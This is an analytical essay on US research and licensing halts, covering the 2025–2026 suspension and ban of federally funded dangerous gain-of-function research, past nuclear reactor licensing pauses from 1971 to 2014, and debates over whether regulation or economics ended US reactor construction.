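In 2024 the Biden administration wrote a successor to P3CO, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. It would also have replaced older rules on dual-use research, which is work that others could misuse. According to Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, the funding agencies would have decided which of their own projects needed the tougher review, as they did under P3CO.

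On 5 May 2025, a day before the 2024 policy was to start, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. It gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 120 days to revise or replace the policy. Agencies had to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" (DGOF) research in the meantime. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether the older rules still governed the research that the 2024 policy would have covered.

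According to Britschgi, an earlier draft of the order reportedly proposed an outright ban on federal funding, and some critics of the research were disappointed to get only a suspension. Most laboratories could probably survive a four-month wait, so much depended on whether OSTP met its deadline.

### How NIH applied the order

Within two days, NIH issued its *Implementation Update* of 7 May 2025, which told scientists to look for DGOF research in their current projects and work out how to stop it safely. The agency also stopped accepting applications for such research. In a second notice on 18 June, *Implementation Update* (2025), NIH said it would end its support for DGOF research by foreign institutions in "countries of concern" or in countries with inadequate oversight. It would suspend all other DGOF projects "at least until implementation of the new policy" and, unlike in the 2014 pause,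 would not consider exceptions.

The suspension also covered far more kinds of research than the 2014 pause, because the order's definition took in any infectious agent or toxin. Research counted as DGOF if it could have "significant societal consequences" and sought or achieved at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making the agent more harmful;
2. disrupting immunity to it or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
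3. making it resistant to useful treatments or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making people more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

### Forty projects, about half of them on tuberculosis

In July 2025 NIH suspended about 40 projects. Science, Nature and the Washington Post first reported the suspensions. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis (TB), then reviewed the awards and counted at least 22 on TB, more than the press had found. Science later put the total at 40, about half on TB, according to a Chinese translation of its article, Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

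NIH had flagged twelve of the TB awards under the third outcome, resistance to treatment. According to Treatment Action Group, most of the suspended studies looked for genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system, and others tried to weaken the bacterium. Researchers commonly confirm that a mutation causes resistance by putting the mutation into a strain that lacks it. A study meant to help doctors treat TB can therefore fall under the literal wording of the order because it makes a strain resistant.

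Whether the TB experiment is dangerous depends on the other half of the definition, the consequences for society. According to the Science article, scientists don't usually expect TB to cause a dangerous outbreak, because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. Antibiotics are less reassuring when the experiment makes the bacterium resistant to one of them. TB's slow spread is a better argument against calling the work dangerous, as is Treatment Action Group's point that the resistance already exists in nature. The suspension of other projects is harder to explain, because they studied the antibodies people make against deadly viruses and did not work directly with a pathogen.

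The Washington Post reported that NIH's specialists had judged nearly a dozen of the TB studies safe, but that Matthew Memoli, the agency's principal deputy director, added them to the list anyway. NIH defended the decision in a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. The agency said NIAID staff had identified every project that could be DGOF, as instructed, but then "inappropriately made an assessment" of which ones really were and shortened the list. Memoli ordered a temporary pause for the full list and left the final decision to a process that OSTP would designate.

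A broad suspension was defensible as a first step, because it does little harm if someone quickly releases the projects that don't belong in it. But NIH had told its experts not to judge which projects those were, and the people who were supposed to decide had not been chosen. Memoli also sent the White House a list of another 172 awards that NIH might suspend, according to Treatment Action Group.

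Scientific societies protested. ASM (2025), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, told NIH director Jay Bhattacharya on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions left the country more vulnerable to infectious disease.

People who wanted the research stopped were also unhappy, because the list included almost no work on viruses. Richard Ebright, the Rutgers biologist who had criticised P3CO, told Britschgi that NIH's virology staff had "simply nullified the executive order" by failing to report dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses. Ebright is a committed opponent of such research, and the charge of deliberate obstruction is hard to check. Still, those viruses were the reason for the 2014 pause, so it is odd that a much broader suspension hardly affected work on them. There was no outside reviewer to examine both complaints.

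### The missed deadline

The 120 days ran out on 2 September 2025 without a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist, had reviewed drafts for NIH until the agency let him go that August. He told Britschgi there was no practical reason for the delay. In the discussions he knew of, officials mostly argued about how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds. Britschgi suggests that the people in charge may have been busy, since OSTP was also writing the administration's AI policy.

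OSTP approved the policy on 20 July 2026, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. That was 441 days after the order. No project had been released when the deadline passed, because NIH had tied the end of the suspension to the new policy rather than to a date.

### What the 2026 policy bans and what it allows

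The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explicitly bars agencies from funding dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. They may fund "potential DGOF" research only after an independent third-party review body (ITPRB) has examined it to "ensure research does not meet the definition of DGOF research".

The ban keeps the order's seven outcomes with a few additions. It covers susceptibility in animals and plants as well as people. It also covers the creation of mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life.

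Potential DGOF research differs from DGOF research mainly in how likely the outcome is. Research is DGOF if it seeks or achieves one of the seven outcomes or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one, and potential DGOF if it "could potentially" achieve one. The policy defines potential as a "non-trivial likelihood" as judged by relevant experts, which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Research in both categories must also be capable of serious harm to society, such as a surge in hospital admissions or a loss of trade. The policy gives no figure for "non-trivial" or "substantial", so two careful reviewers could put the same experiment in different categories.

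A potential DGOF project has to go through five steps:

1. The lead scientist decides whether the work could be DGOF and attests to the answer in writing.
2. If it could be, the scientist and a review committee at the institution make a first comparison of risks and benefits before applying.
3. If an agency is considering the proposal for funding, they prepare a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiment so that no DGOF research takes place.
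4. The ITPRB reviews the material, within 90 days where practicable, and makes a recommendation.
5. The agency decides. If it funds the work, the scientist must follow the plan, and the institution's committee checks at least once a year.

P3CO's reviewers could accept work on an enhanced pathogen if they thought the safeguards were good enough, but the ITPRB's task is to confirm that a project is not DGOF. A scientist whose experiment falls under the ban therefore gains little by building a safer laboratory. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, objected to this approach in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, arguing that the United States should be "investing in facilities and training" to make the research safe instead of risking a prohibition on useful work.

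The ban leaves reviewers some discretion, however. Under a footnote to the definition of DGOF research, they should weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures against its potential harm, so a generous reviewer might conclude that a risky vaccine experiment is useful enough not to count as DGOF. A strict reviewer could instead cite the definition of the risk mitigation plan, which is "not a plan on how to allow for" DGOF or even potential DGOF research. That definition is hard to reconcile with the rule that agencies may fund potential DGOF research after review.

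The ban also applies only to federal money. Institutions that receive federal life science funding must report any privately funded DGOF work once a year, but according to the policy, stopping that work would take a new statute.

### The case for the policy, and the objections

When Trump signed the order in 2025, Bhattacharya argued that the research does not protect anyone from pandemics and might cause one by accident. With the order, he said, "the public can say 'no, don't take this risk.'" The 2026 ban fits well with the view that a halt should be declared openly, since anyone can read what the government won't fund. In *Announcement*, Bhattacharya (2026) called the ban the first "explicit prohibition" on research that could endanger American lives. ASPR adds that the policy turns several "complex and subjective policies into a single, clear standard" and will restore public trust.

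Bhattacharya also wrote in the Wall Street Journal that funding agencies would no longer be able to grade their own homework, according to Huxiu. The policy addresses a weakness of P3CO, whose reviewers saw only the projects that agencies chose to send them. The ITPRB may audit up to a quarter of the attestations in which scientists say their work is not DGOF. It must also name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and publish an annual report on its recommendations. But its independence is limited, because the funding agencies set it up, government officials sit on it, and it only advises the agency that will pay for the work.

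Fewer people are convinced by the promise of a clear standard. Marc Lipsitch, now at Stanford University, has long argued for stricter controls on risky pathogen research. But he told Science that the ways officials might apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The footnote and the definition of the mitigation plan show how officials could apply the same text either way.

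SEJ quotes Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosafety expert at Johns Hopkins University, as saying that the policy is meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" connected with infectious diseases. Gronvall also points out that scientists do experiments because they can't always predict the results.

The policy's penalties make this unpredictability risky for scientists. A scientist whose work unexpectedly looks like DGOF research must stop immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. Anyone who fails to recognise and report it may lose current federal funding and be barred from federal life science funding for up to five years. Institutions face penalties too. A careful scientist might well give up a borderline experiment that the ITPRB would have approved, and scientists said much the same about the 2014 pause.

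Gronvall's claim about motive is harder to support. ASPR says the policy is "not intended to impede" basic or applied research, and the text does not prohibit developing essential medical products. But vague rules and heavy penalties can discourage research even if nobody in government wants them to.

The ITPRB could do a lot to answer Lipsitch by publishing its reasons for accepting some borderline projects and rejecting others. Scientists would then soon learn what "substantial risk" means in practice.

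### Waiting for the reviewer

Under the 2026 policy, the suspension stays in force until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the review. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) dates the policy's release to 28 July, eight days after OSTP approved it, so the deadlines vary slightly depending on which date is used as the start.

| What must exist | Who must supply it | Time allowed | Counted from 20 July | Counted from 28 July |
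|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ITPRB | Federal funding agencies | 90 days | 18 October 2026 | 26 October 2026 |
| Guidance to research institutions | Federal funding agencies | 120 days | 17 November 2026 | 25 November 2026 |
| Review committees at institutions | The institutions | 180 days | 16 January 2027 | 24 January 2027 |

By early December 2026, the dates for the ITPRB and the guidance had passed under either way of counting, and no agency appears to have announced either. In September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed all the flagged projects as paused. Officials may have chosen members or drafted guidance privately, but scientists can't submit projects to the ITPRB until an agency announces it.

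The suspension could last well into 2027 even if agencies meet their remaining deadlines. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's notice of 28 July, gives 120 days for the guidance that must come out before the suspension ends. But the policy also gives departments 180 days to issue their own guidance, and the clause extending the suspension comes directly after that deadline. The wording covers "departments and agencies" together, so one slow department might hold up the rest. If everything were in place by 16 January 2027 and the ITPRB took its full 90 days to review the first projects, scientists who lost their funding in July 2025 would get a recommendation in mid-April 2027, about 21 months later.

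Urgent research also has to wait until the ITPRB exists. Agency heads may ask for a review within 30 days if a project is critical to national security or necessary for responding to a declared health emergency, but the ITPRB carries out those reviews too.

At least 40 projects have now waited about 17 months, with no reported approvals, and NIH has paused at least several more since the first group, according to Huxiu. Unlike the European governments that denied their halt on GM crops, the US government openly suspended this work in its original order, so "de facto moratorium" is a poor name for the first 14 months. The term fits better from July 2026, when the government said potential DGOF research could be funded if it passed a review, but nobody could yet carry out that review.

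Some of the paused projects may turn out to be DGOF research, and the ban would then end their federal funding permanently. Others, perhaps including the antibody studies, may not need the ITPRB at all. For now, all of them remain paused. Scientists who object to the ban have to persuade the White House to change its policy, which OSTP must review at least every four years. Those waiting for their projects to be reviewed only need agencies to appoint the reviewers and publish the guidance.

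## Who was able to end the US reactor licensing halts

Federal agencies can end the suspension of gain-of-function projects themselves, whereas California's Energy Commission has to wait for others to solve the waste problem. One would expect a halt to end sooner when the body that imposed it can also supply what is missing. US reactor licensing offers a test of this, because federal regulators stopped it several times between 1971 and 2014 over work that their own staff could largely do. For comparison, the Shoreham and Seabrook reactors needed the cooperation of state governments in the 1980s, which refused.

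### Two licences for one reactor

A company needed two approvals from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to build and run a nuclear plant. For the construction permit, the AEC did not require final technical data, only "reasonable assurance" that the company could build and run the plant at that site without undue risk to the public, according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, published by the NRC (Walker and Wellock, 2010). Once the plant was finished, the AEC licensed the company to load fuel and start only after checking that the plant fully met the safety requirements.

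Officials let construction begin while safety questions were still open. They knew this was debatable but accepted it because reactors were new and the government wanted many of them quickly.

A halt hurts some applicants much more than others. A company waiting for a construction permit has a site and a preliminary design, but one waiting for an operating licence may have a complete power station that earns nothing. Regulators could reduce the harm to companies waiting for an operating licence by letting them load fuel and test their reactors at very low power before deciding on full operation.

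### Environmental reviews after Calvert Cliffs

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force from January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their actions. The AEC read it narrowly. It planned to rely on other agencies' assessments, and its licensing boards would discuss environmental issues only if someone raised them. Environmentalists sued over the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland.

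On 23 July 1971, a federal appeals court ruled in *Calvert Cliffs' Coord. Com. v. United States A. E. Com'n* (1971) that the AEC's "crabbed interpretation of NEPA makes a mockery of the Act". The court said the agency could not "sit back, like an umpire", and ordered it to revise its rules. The AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, persuaded his colleagues not to appeal. That October, he told industry leaders not to expect the agency "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles".

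The agency now had to write many environmental statements. *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5* (Davis, 2019) quotes an AEC report that counted 65 applications, covering 97 reactors, at the start of 1972. For each of 60 environmental reviews, the staff had to draft a statement, send it out for comment and prepare a final version. Reactor owners did part of the work, and their engineering firms had to hire many more people to help, according to *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 3* (Davis, 2018).

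The court ruling accounts for at most the last ten months of the 17-month halt in major licensing that Davis blames on it. Davis says the halt ended in May 1972, so it must have begun around the start of 1971, about half a year before the judges ruled. The AEC more cautiously called the new environmental duties "a principal factor". Another factor was probably the number of applications, which Walker and Wellock report had "all but overwhelmed" the licensing staff even before the ruling.

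Most construction continued in the meantime. Resources, an environmental policy magazine, reported in 1971 that the AEC had stopped part of the work at only a few sites. In November the AEC let construction continue at Calvert Cliffs itself, reasoning that this would do little environmental harm and that stopping would be very expensive.

The AEC had less success when it tried to start reactors without finishing the reviews. It gave the Quad Cities plant in Illinois an interim licence to run at up to half its capacity. In December 1971, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked that licence in *Izaak Walton League of Am. v. Schlesinger*. The AEC could therefore supply the missing statements but could not waive them on its own.

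Congress was worried about the electricity supply. The head of the Federal Power Commission had warned that nuclear plants not yet running made up 16% of the country's planned reserve for the summer of 1972, and more than 40% in several regions. *Public Law 92-307* (1972) allowed the AEC to issue temporary operating licences to plants essential to a reliable supply. For older applications, the agency could do so before the final environmental statement was complete, although it still had to satisfy NEPA. The law did not end the general halt, because major licensing had already resumed when President Nixon signed it on 2 June, but it may have helped individual plants. By 1973 the AEC had cut the average environmental review for a construction permit to less than ten months.

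### New safety requirements after Three Mile Island

The 1979 halt began with an accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from one of the plant's two reactors. The operators misread what was happening and reduced the emergency cooling to a trickle. About half of the reactor core melted, but very little radioactivity escaped.

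By then the NRC had replaced the AEC as regulator. Both agencies had assumed that the most likely cause of such an accident was a break in a large pipe, and had paid much less attention to small failures that operators could make worse. The NRC stopped granting operating licences to plants nearing completion and began work on stricter requirements for operator training, control rooms and emergency planning.

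Walker and Wellock date the end of the pause on fuel loading and low-power testing to February 1980, 11 months after the accident. According to NRC (1980), an internal progress review, the agency took the requirements for the next plants from its post-accident action plan. The first three fuel-loading licences went to Sequoyah, North Anna 2 and Salem 2 that March and April. North Anna 2 received the first full-power licence in August, 17 months after the accident, and more than 40 other reactors received theirs over the next nine years.

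The owners had to meet these requirements themselves, by training their operators and changing their plants, but the NRC decided what the requirements were and how many had to be in place before licensing resumed. It was still revising them when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. If the NRC had waited to resume licensing until it had learned all it could from Three Mile Island, the halt might have lasted most of the decade.

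The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island was already shut down for refuelling when the accident happened, and the NRC did not let it restart until 1985.

### Waste confidence, 2012 to 2014

The third halt concerned spent fuel, for which the United States still has no repository. For years the NRC had licensed reactors under its "waste confidence" rule, a general finding about the later storage and disposal of spent fuel that spared the agency from studying the question again for every plant. In June 2012 a federal appeals court struck down the latest version of the rule in *New York v. NRC*. The court told the agency to consider that a repository might never be built, and to look harder at leaks and fires in spent fuel pools, according to NRC (2014), the press release announcing the end of the halt.

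On 7 August 2012 the NRC suspended final decisions on new reactors, longer licences for existing reactors and renewals for spent fuel storage sites. Staff kept reviewing the applications, so companies could work through other questions in the meantime. The agency also made an early exception for small research and test reactors. Their licence renewals resumed in April 2013, according to *Continued Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel*, the NRC's list of its orders and papers on the subject.

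The NRC gave its staff 24 months to write a new rule and a generic environmental study, meaning one study that would serve for every reactor site. The staff worked out the effects of storing spent fuel over three periods:

- for 60 years after a reactor's licensed life;
- for 100 years after that;
- indefinitely, because no repository ever opens.

They published a draft in September 2013 and held 13 public meetings, some delayed by a government shutdown that October. The commissioners approved the final rule on 26 August 2014. It was published on 19 September and took effect 30 days later, so the suspension lasted a little over 26 months.

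The NRC also gave directions for resolving waste disputes in 21 contested cases. That figure excludes any uncontested applications, so more decisions may have been waiting.

The NRC could satisfy the court with a study because the judges had found fault with its analysis. NEPA requires an agency to examine the environmental effects of a decision before making it, but the agency may then proceed even if some of those effects are bad. The NRC could therefore comply by describing a future without a repository. California's law requires a demonstrated and approved way to dispose of the waste, which the state cannot produce through analysis. The lack of a repository has kept California's condition unmet for 50 years, while it delayed the NRC for about two.

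Someone who thinks reactors should wait for a repository could fairly object that the NRC ended the halt with a written analysis and left the disposal problem unsolved. The country had no more disposal capacity in October 2014 than in August 2012. But the halt was still useful, because the agency had been licensing reactors without a proper account of what would happen if disposal failed altogether, and the halt led it to produce one that the public could read and criticise.

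### Shoreham and Seabrook

The NRC had much more trouble with a condition that state and local governments had to help meet. After the confused evacuation around Three Mile Island, Congress pressed the agency to improve emergency planning. The NRC's new rule required every reactor owner to have a plan for evacuating people within ten miles of the plant. The owner was supposed to prepare the plan with state and local police, fire and civil defence authorities. According to Walker and Wellock, the NRC recognised that a state or local government could try to stop a reactor by refusing to take part, but the agency had no power to make these governments cooperate.

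On Long Island, Suffolk County and the state of New York refused. The Long Island Lighting Company had received its construction permit for the Shoreham plant in 1973, six years before the accident that led to the new rule. Governor Mario Cuomo and other state officials said that nobody could evacuate Long Island in a serious accident. The plant's supporters replied, correctly, that the rule required evacuation plans only for the ten-mile zone, but residents outside the zone might also have tried to leave and blocked the roads.

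The Seabrook plant is in New Hampshire, but part of the ten-mile planning zone around it lies in Massachusetts. New Hampshire helped with the emergency plan. After Chernobyl, Governor Michael Dukakis of Massachusetts decided not to cooperate, arguing that nobody could evacuate the crowded beaches near the plant in time.

The NRC could not make governors cooperate, so it changed which emergency plans it would accept. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 97-415* (1983) already let it license a reactor without an approved state or local plan if a "State, local, or utility plan" gave reasonable assurance of safety. In 1988 the NRC went further with what it called the realism rule, under which it would assume that in a real emergency state and local governments would do all they could to protect people, whatever they had said beforehand. When they refused to plan, the NRC and the federal emergency agency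 would judge the company's own plan instead.

The assumption is plausible, since a governor is unlikely to keep the police at home during a nuclear accident. It also gets some support from Three Mile Island, where about 144,000 people left the area calmly over five days. But officials there were trying their best and were still confused and uncertain because they had not prepared. A police force that has never practised an evacuation plan will probably carry it out worse than one that has. The realism rule accepted a prediction that officials would cooperate in place of their actual cooperation. That is a weaker safeguard, though it was enough for the NRC to license a plant.

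Under this rule Seabrook received its operating licence in 1990, 17 years after its owners applied for a construction permit. Shoreham received a low-power licence and then, in 1989, a full-power one, but it never ran commercially. The company agreed in a settlement with the state not to operate the plant, in return for concessions.

The different outcomes probably depended on what else each state controlled. The plant, the company and its customers were all in New York, and states regulate what customers pay for electricity, so New York could offer the company a better deal than years of further conflict. Massachusetts had less leverage over a plant in New Hampshire, which wanted it to open. Once the NRC stopped requiring Massachusetts to cooperate, its governor's refusal no longer prevented a licence.

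### How well the pattern holds

| Case | What was missing | Who could supply it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvert Cliffs | Environmental statements | The AEC, with help from reactor owners | About 17 months, not all due to the ruling |
| Three Mile Island | New safety requirements | The NRC, though owners had to meet them | 11 months to fuel loading, 17 to full power |
| Waste confidence | A study of storage without a repository | The NRC | About 26 months |
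| Seabrook | Massachusetts' part in an emergency plan | Massachusetts, until the NRC accepted the owners' plan | Under four years from Chernobyl to the licence |
| Shoreham | New York's part in an emergency plan | New York, until the NRC accepted the company's plan | The plant never ran commercially |

In all three general halts, the regulator could do most of the missing work itself, and none lasted much more than two years. A smaller episode in 1976 fits this pattern. That July, an appeals court found that the NRC had not properly supported a rule on the environmental effects of reprocessing and nuclear waste. NRC (1976) announced on 13 August that it would issue no construction permits or full-power licences until its staff had completed a new analysis. Two finished plants were ready or nearly ready for a licence, and two more would be within four months. The agency could estimate dates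 because its own staff would do the work. It expected the analysis in about seven weeks and thought an interim rule might follow by December.

However, five or six cases are too few to establish much, and they differ in other ways that could explain the result. Most importantly, the regulators mostly had to produce documents. A study of indefinite storage takes a couple of years, whereas a repository takes decades, even in Sweden, where the people who needed one could develop it themselves. The halts might have been short because the missing items were easy to produce, and who had to produce them may have mattered less. A case in which a regulator had to wait for someone else's report, or had to build something difficult itself, would help separate these two explanations, but none of these halts is a clean example of either.

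The NRC also wanted to resume licensing. In its 1976 announcement, it pointed out that idle plants cost money, and it thought the new analysis was extremely unlikely to change any reactor's design. But in December 1977 it suspended its decisions on recycling plutonium from spent fuel for about two years. Judge Adams, writing for a federal appeals court, noted that it did so partly in deference to President Carter. The NRC could have continued that work at any time but chose not to.

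Other halts show even more clearly that the power to end one is not enough. European governments could have adopted their own labelling rules for GM crops much sooner than they did, and US agencies are late in setting up the review body for gain-of-function research. In both cases, the officials who could act were under less pressure than the people waiting for them. By contrast, the AEC in 1971 faced angry utilities, finished or half-finished reactors all over the country, and a warning that some regions might run short of electricity the following summer.

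Such pressure can also lead a regulator to adopt an inadequate solution. In 1971, small-scale tests raised doubts about the emergency systems that cool a reactor core. The AEC published interim safety criteria that June, before its own task force had finished its study. Walker and Wellock conclude that the agency "acted hastily" to protect public confidence and avoid delays. When news of the tests spread, critics called for a licensing moratorium anyway. The AEC then had to hold 135 days of hearings, which led to small but important changes in the criteria. Scientists at the AEC's own laboratories had shared some of the critics' doubts, so the agency could have known that the interim criteria were weak.

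Courts provided a partial check on this. In 1971, 1976 and 2012, judges ruled that an agency's environmental work was inadequate, and the Quad Cities order stopped the AEC from taking a shortcut. The NRC could write the missing study in 2012, but it knew that its opponents could challenge the result in court. After Three Mile Island, nobody outside the NRC had a comparable say over when the new safety requirements were good enough for licensing to restart. That pause was the shortest of the three, at least for fuel loading, although the NRC was still working on the lessons of the accident seven years later.

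## Whether conditions or costs stopped new reactors

The pauses in federal licensing were too short to explain why American companies stopped building reactors. The NRC kept licensing finished plants after Three Mile Island, but from 1980 to 2011 it gave nobody permission to start building a new commercial reactor, according to its table *Commercial Nuclear Power Plant Licensing History 1955–2024*.

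Judging by applications and approvals, the first few years of that gap look like a de facto moratorium. According to the agency's list of *Canceled Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors*, about 25 proposed reactors were under review for construction permits at the start of 1980. The NRC approved none of them, and by the end of 1983 their owners had cancelled them all. But from 1979 on, companies also cancelled 35 reactors that already had construction permits, so an explanation has to cover both groups.

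### Rules or economics

In *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, written for the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, Ted Nordhaus argues that safety rules drove up US reactor costs, which jumped twice, each time after regulators rewrote their requirements. Reactors finished under the rules that followed the 1971 Calvert Cliffs ruling took over two years longer to build and cost about 25% more than earlier ones. Reactors under construction during the Three Mile Island accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished before it, and took 2.2 times as long to build.

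Nordhaus argues that hearings and paperwork are the smaller part of the regulatory burden, because "the real costs are literally embedded in the designs of reactors themselves". His example is the EPR, a French design with two containment systems and four independent backup cooling systems. It needs roughly twice as much steel and cement per megawatt as any earlier commercial reactor.

The energy researchers Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman think the economy mattered more. In a post by Koomey, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, they accept that the new rules raised costs and delayed plants. But growth in electricity demand slowed from about 7% a year until the early 1970s to about 3%. A utility planning 12 years ahead would expect demand to more than double at the old rate but rise only 43% at the new one.

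Utilities therefore ended up with far more generating capacity than they needed. They normally aim for 15% to 20% more capacity than peak demand. That margin reached 27% in 1974 and 35% in 1975, and stayed at 30% or more until 1984. Meanwhile, interest rates peaked at around 20% between 1979 and 1981. A 1978 law also allowed independent power producers to enter the market, so utilities could buy electricity instead of building plants.

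Both regulatory and economic causes were visible by 1971, when, as Davis reports, the Atomic Energy Commission attributed rising costs to licensing delays, safety changes to existing designs, late deliveries, scarce skilled labour and inflation.

### Cancellations before and after Three Mile Island

The NRC lists 93 reactors that companies cancelled between 1974 and 1995, 28 of them (30%) before 1979. *Three Mile Island* (Hultman and Koomey, 2013) gives a higher share, with 40% of all US cancellations from 1960 to 2010 coming before the 1979 accident. The shares probably differ because the NRC counts only reactors for which it had opened an application. According to Koomey, the last US order came in 1978, and companies eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

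The accident therefore didn't start the decline. Regulation still might have, since the first of Nordhaus's two jumps dates from the early 1970s. But the earliest cancellations on the NRC's list are from 1974, the year the surplus of power stations appeared and two years after licensing resumed under the new environmental rules. Companies may have needed that time to work out what the rules would cost them. The surplus seems the simpler explanation, because a utility with too many power stations has little reason to build another under any rules.

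Regulation may have caused even some of the early cancellations. San Diego Gas & Electric gave up its two planned Sundesert reactors in 1978, two years after California barred new reactors until there was a way to dispose of their waste.

After the accident, companies more often abandoned reactors that already had construction permits. Only five of the 28 reactors cancelled before 1979 had permits, compared with 35 of the 65 cancelled later. Owners who give up a permitted reactor may lose a lot of money they have already spent, so finishing must have become much less attractive. Either new safety requirements or an interest rate of 20% could have caused that change.

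In *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, Poberejsky and Gex (2024) tried to isolate the effect of the Three Mile Island accident with a method called synthetic control. The method combines data from other countries into an artificial United States that matches the real one before 1979, then measures how far the two diverge afterward. They concluded that without the accident the country could have about 200 more reactors today.

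That estimate assumes the United States would otherwise have kept pace with countries that went on building. This is doubtful because American interest rates and electricity markets changed around the time of the accident, and the state owned much of the industry in France and South Korea. The method also measures everything that followed the accident, including public fear, so even a correct estimate would not show how much the NRC's conditions contributed.

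### What reactors cost, and why

Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Nordhaus published the broadest cost study in 2016. It covered 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58% of all reactors ever built, according to the Breakthrough Institute's summary, *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. They compared "overnight" costs, which exclude interest, as if each reactor were built in a night. Costs rose much faster in the United States than in most of the other countries, and in South Korea they fell. They concluded that nuclear technology has no built-in tendency to become more expensive.

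If so, something about the United States made its reactors expensive. Safety regulation is one candidate, but the summary also mentions standard designs, single developers and the structure of the power industry. According to the summary, St. Lucie 2 in Florida took only six years and cost about $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, while other reactors were taking far longer. A well-run project could evidently succeed under the rules that followed the accident.

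Two groups of critics published replies. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) objected in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* that costs had risen from the 1970s onwards in almost every country the study covered. The exception was South Korea, where the figures came from the nuclear utility and nobody had audited them. They also thought the French cost figures were far too low. Adding the engineering and interest costs that the French source had left out raised the total from €73 billion to €106 billion.

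*Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, by Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, compares reactors with other power projects. Reactors went over budget by 117% on average, hydroelectric dams by 71%, and coal, gas and similar plants by 13%. More than 97% of the 180 reactors in the sample, from seven countries, went over budget. Rules specific to the United States can't explain such a widespread pattern, though other countries also tightened their safety rules.

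American reactor costs had also risen steeply before the Three Mile Island accident. The Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* reports a 190% increase across the 48 reactors begun after 1966 and finished before the accident. The requirements imposed after the accident cannot have caused that increase, although earlier ones may have contributed.

None of these comparisons separates safety requirements from other causes of rising cost. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) came closer by splitting the cost of one common Westinghouse design into 61 items and comparing prices in 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs such as engineering offices, site supervisors and temporary buildings accounted for 72% of the increase, even though the reactor design had stayed the same.

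Safety rules could raise indirect costs, because someone has to document and inspect the work and redo whatever fails. The government database behind the figures also lists changing designs, low worker morale and companies' own reactions to new rules.

The researchers then studied the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in. Its construction cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed the increase to three main causes:

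- **Safety checks on site, about 30%.** Inspectors and quality controls slowed the crews down.
- **Declining performance, about 40%.** Crews worked less productively for reasons such as poor organisation, which no rule required.
- **Research and development, about 30%.** This includes a new design with steel five times as thick.

The 30% figure is the best available estimate of what safety enforcement added, but it covers direct construction costs for a single structure, which made up only 3% to 4% of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987. The researchers also had to judge why crews had slowed down. Safety was one motive for the new design, so the full share due to safety is probably above 30%. But companies might have wanted some of that extra safety without a rule, so the share due to regulation could be smaller.

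The evidence on labour is mixed. The amount of steel and concrete that nuclear workers installed per hour fell sharply between 1979 and 1980, when the NRC was tightening its requirements. But craft workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because of poor management. They often had to wait for tools or materials, or for another crew to move.

### How a rule can stop reactors without refusing any

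A company borrows heavily to build a reactor and earns nothing from it until it runs, so any delay adds interest. According to Gilbert and colleagues, interest made up 46% of the upfront cost of an average US reactor. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus left interest out of their study, so it understates the cost of regulation if regulators caused the delays.

The table shows what the owner of a hypothetical reactor would owe on completion if the work cost $5 billion, paid in equal instalments at the end of each year.

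| Time to build | At 5% interest | At 10% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $5.7 billion | $6.4 billion |
| 12 years | $6.6 billion | $8.9 billion |

Around 1980, American reactor owners faced both longer construction times and higher interest rates. Doubling the construction time at 5% interest adds about $1 billion to the cost of a reactor, and doubling the interest rate on a six-year project adds about $0.8 billion. Doubling both adds $3.2 billion. Roughly $1.5 billion of that comes from the interaction between the delay and the interest rate, so there is no correct way to divide it between regulators and the economy.

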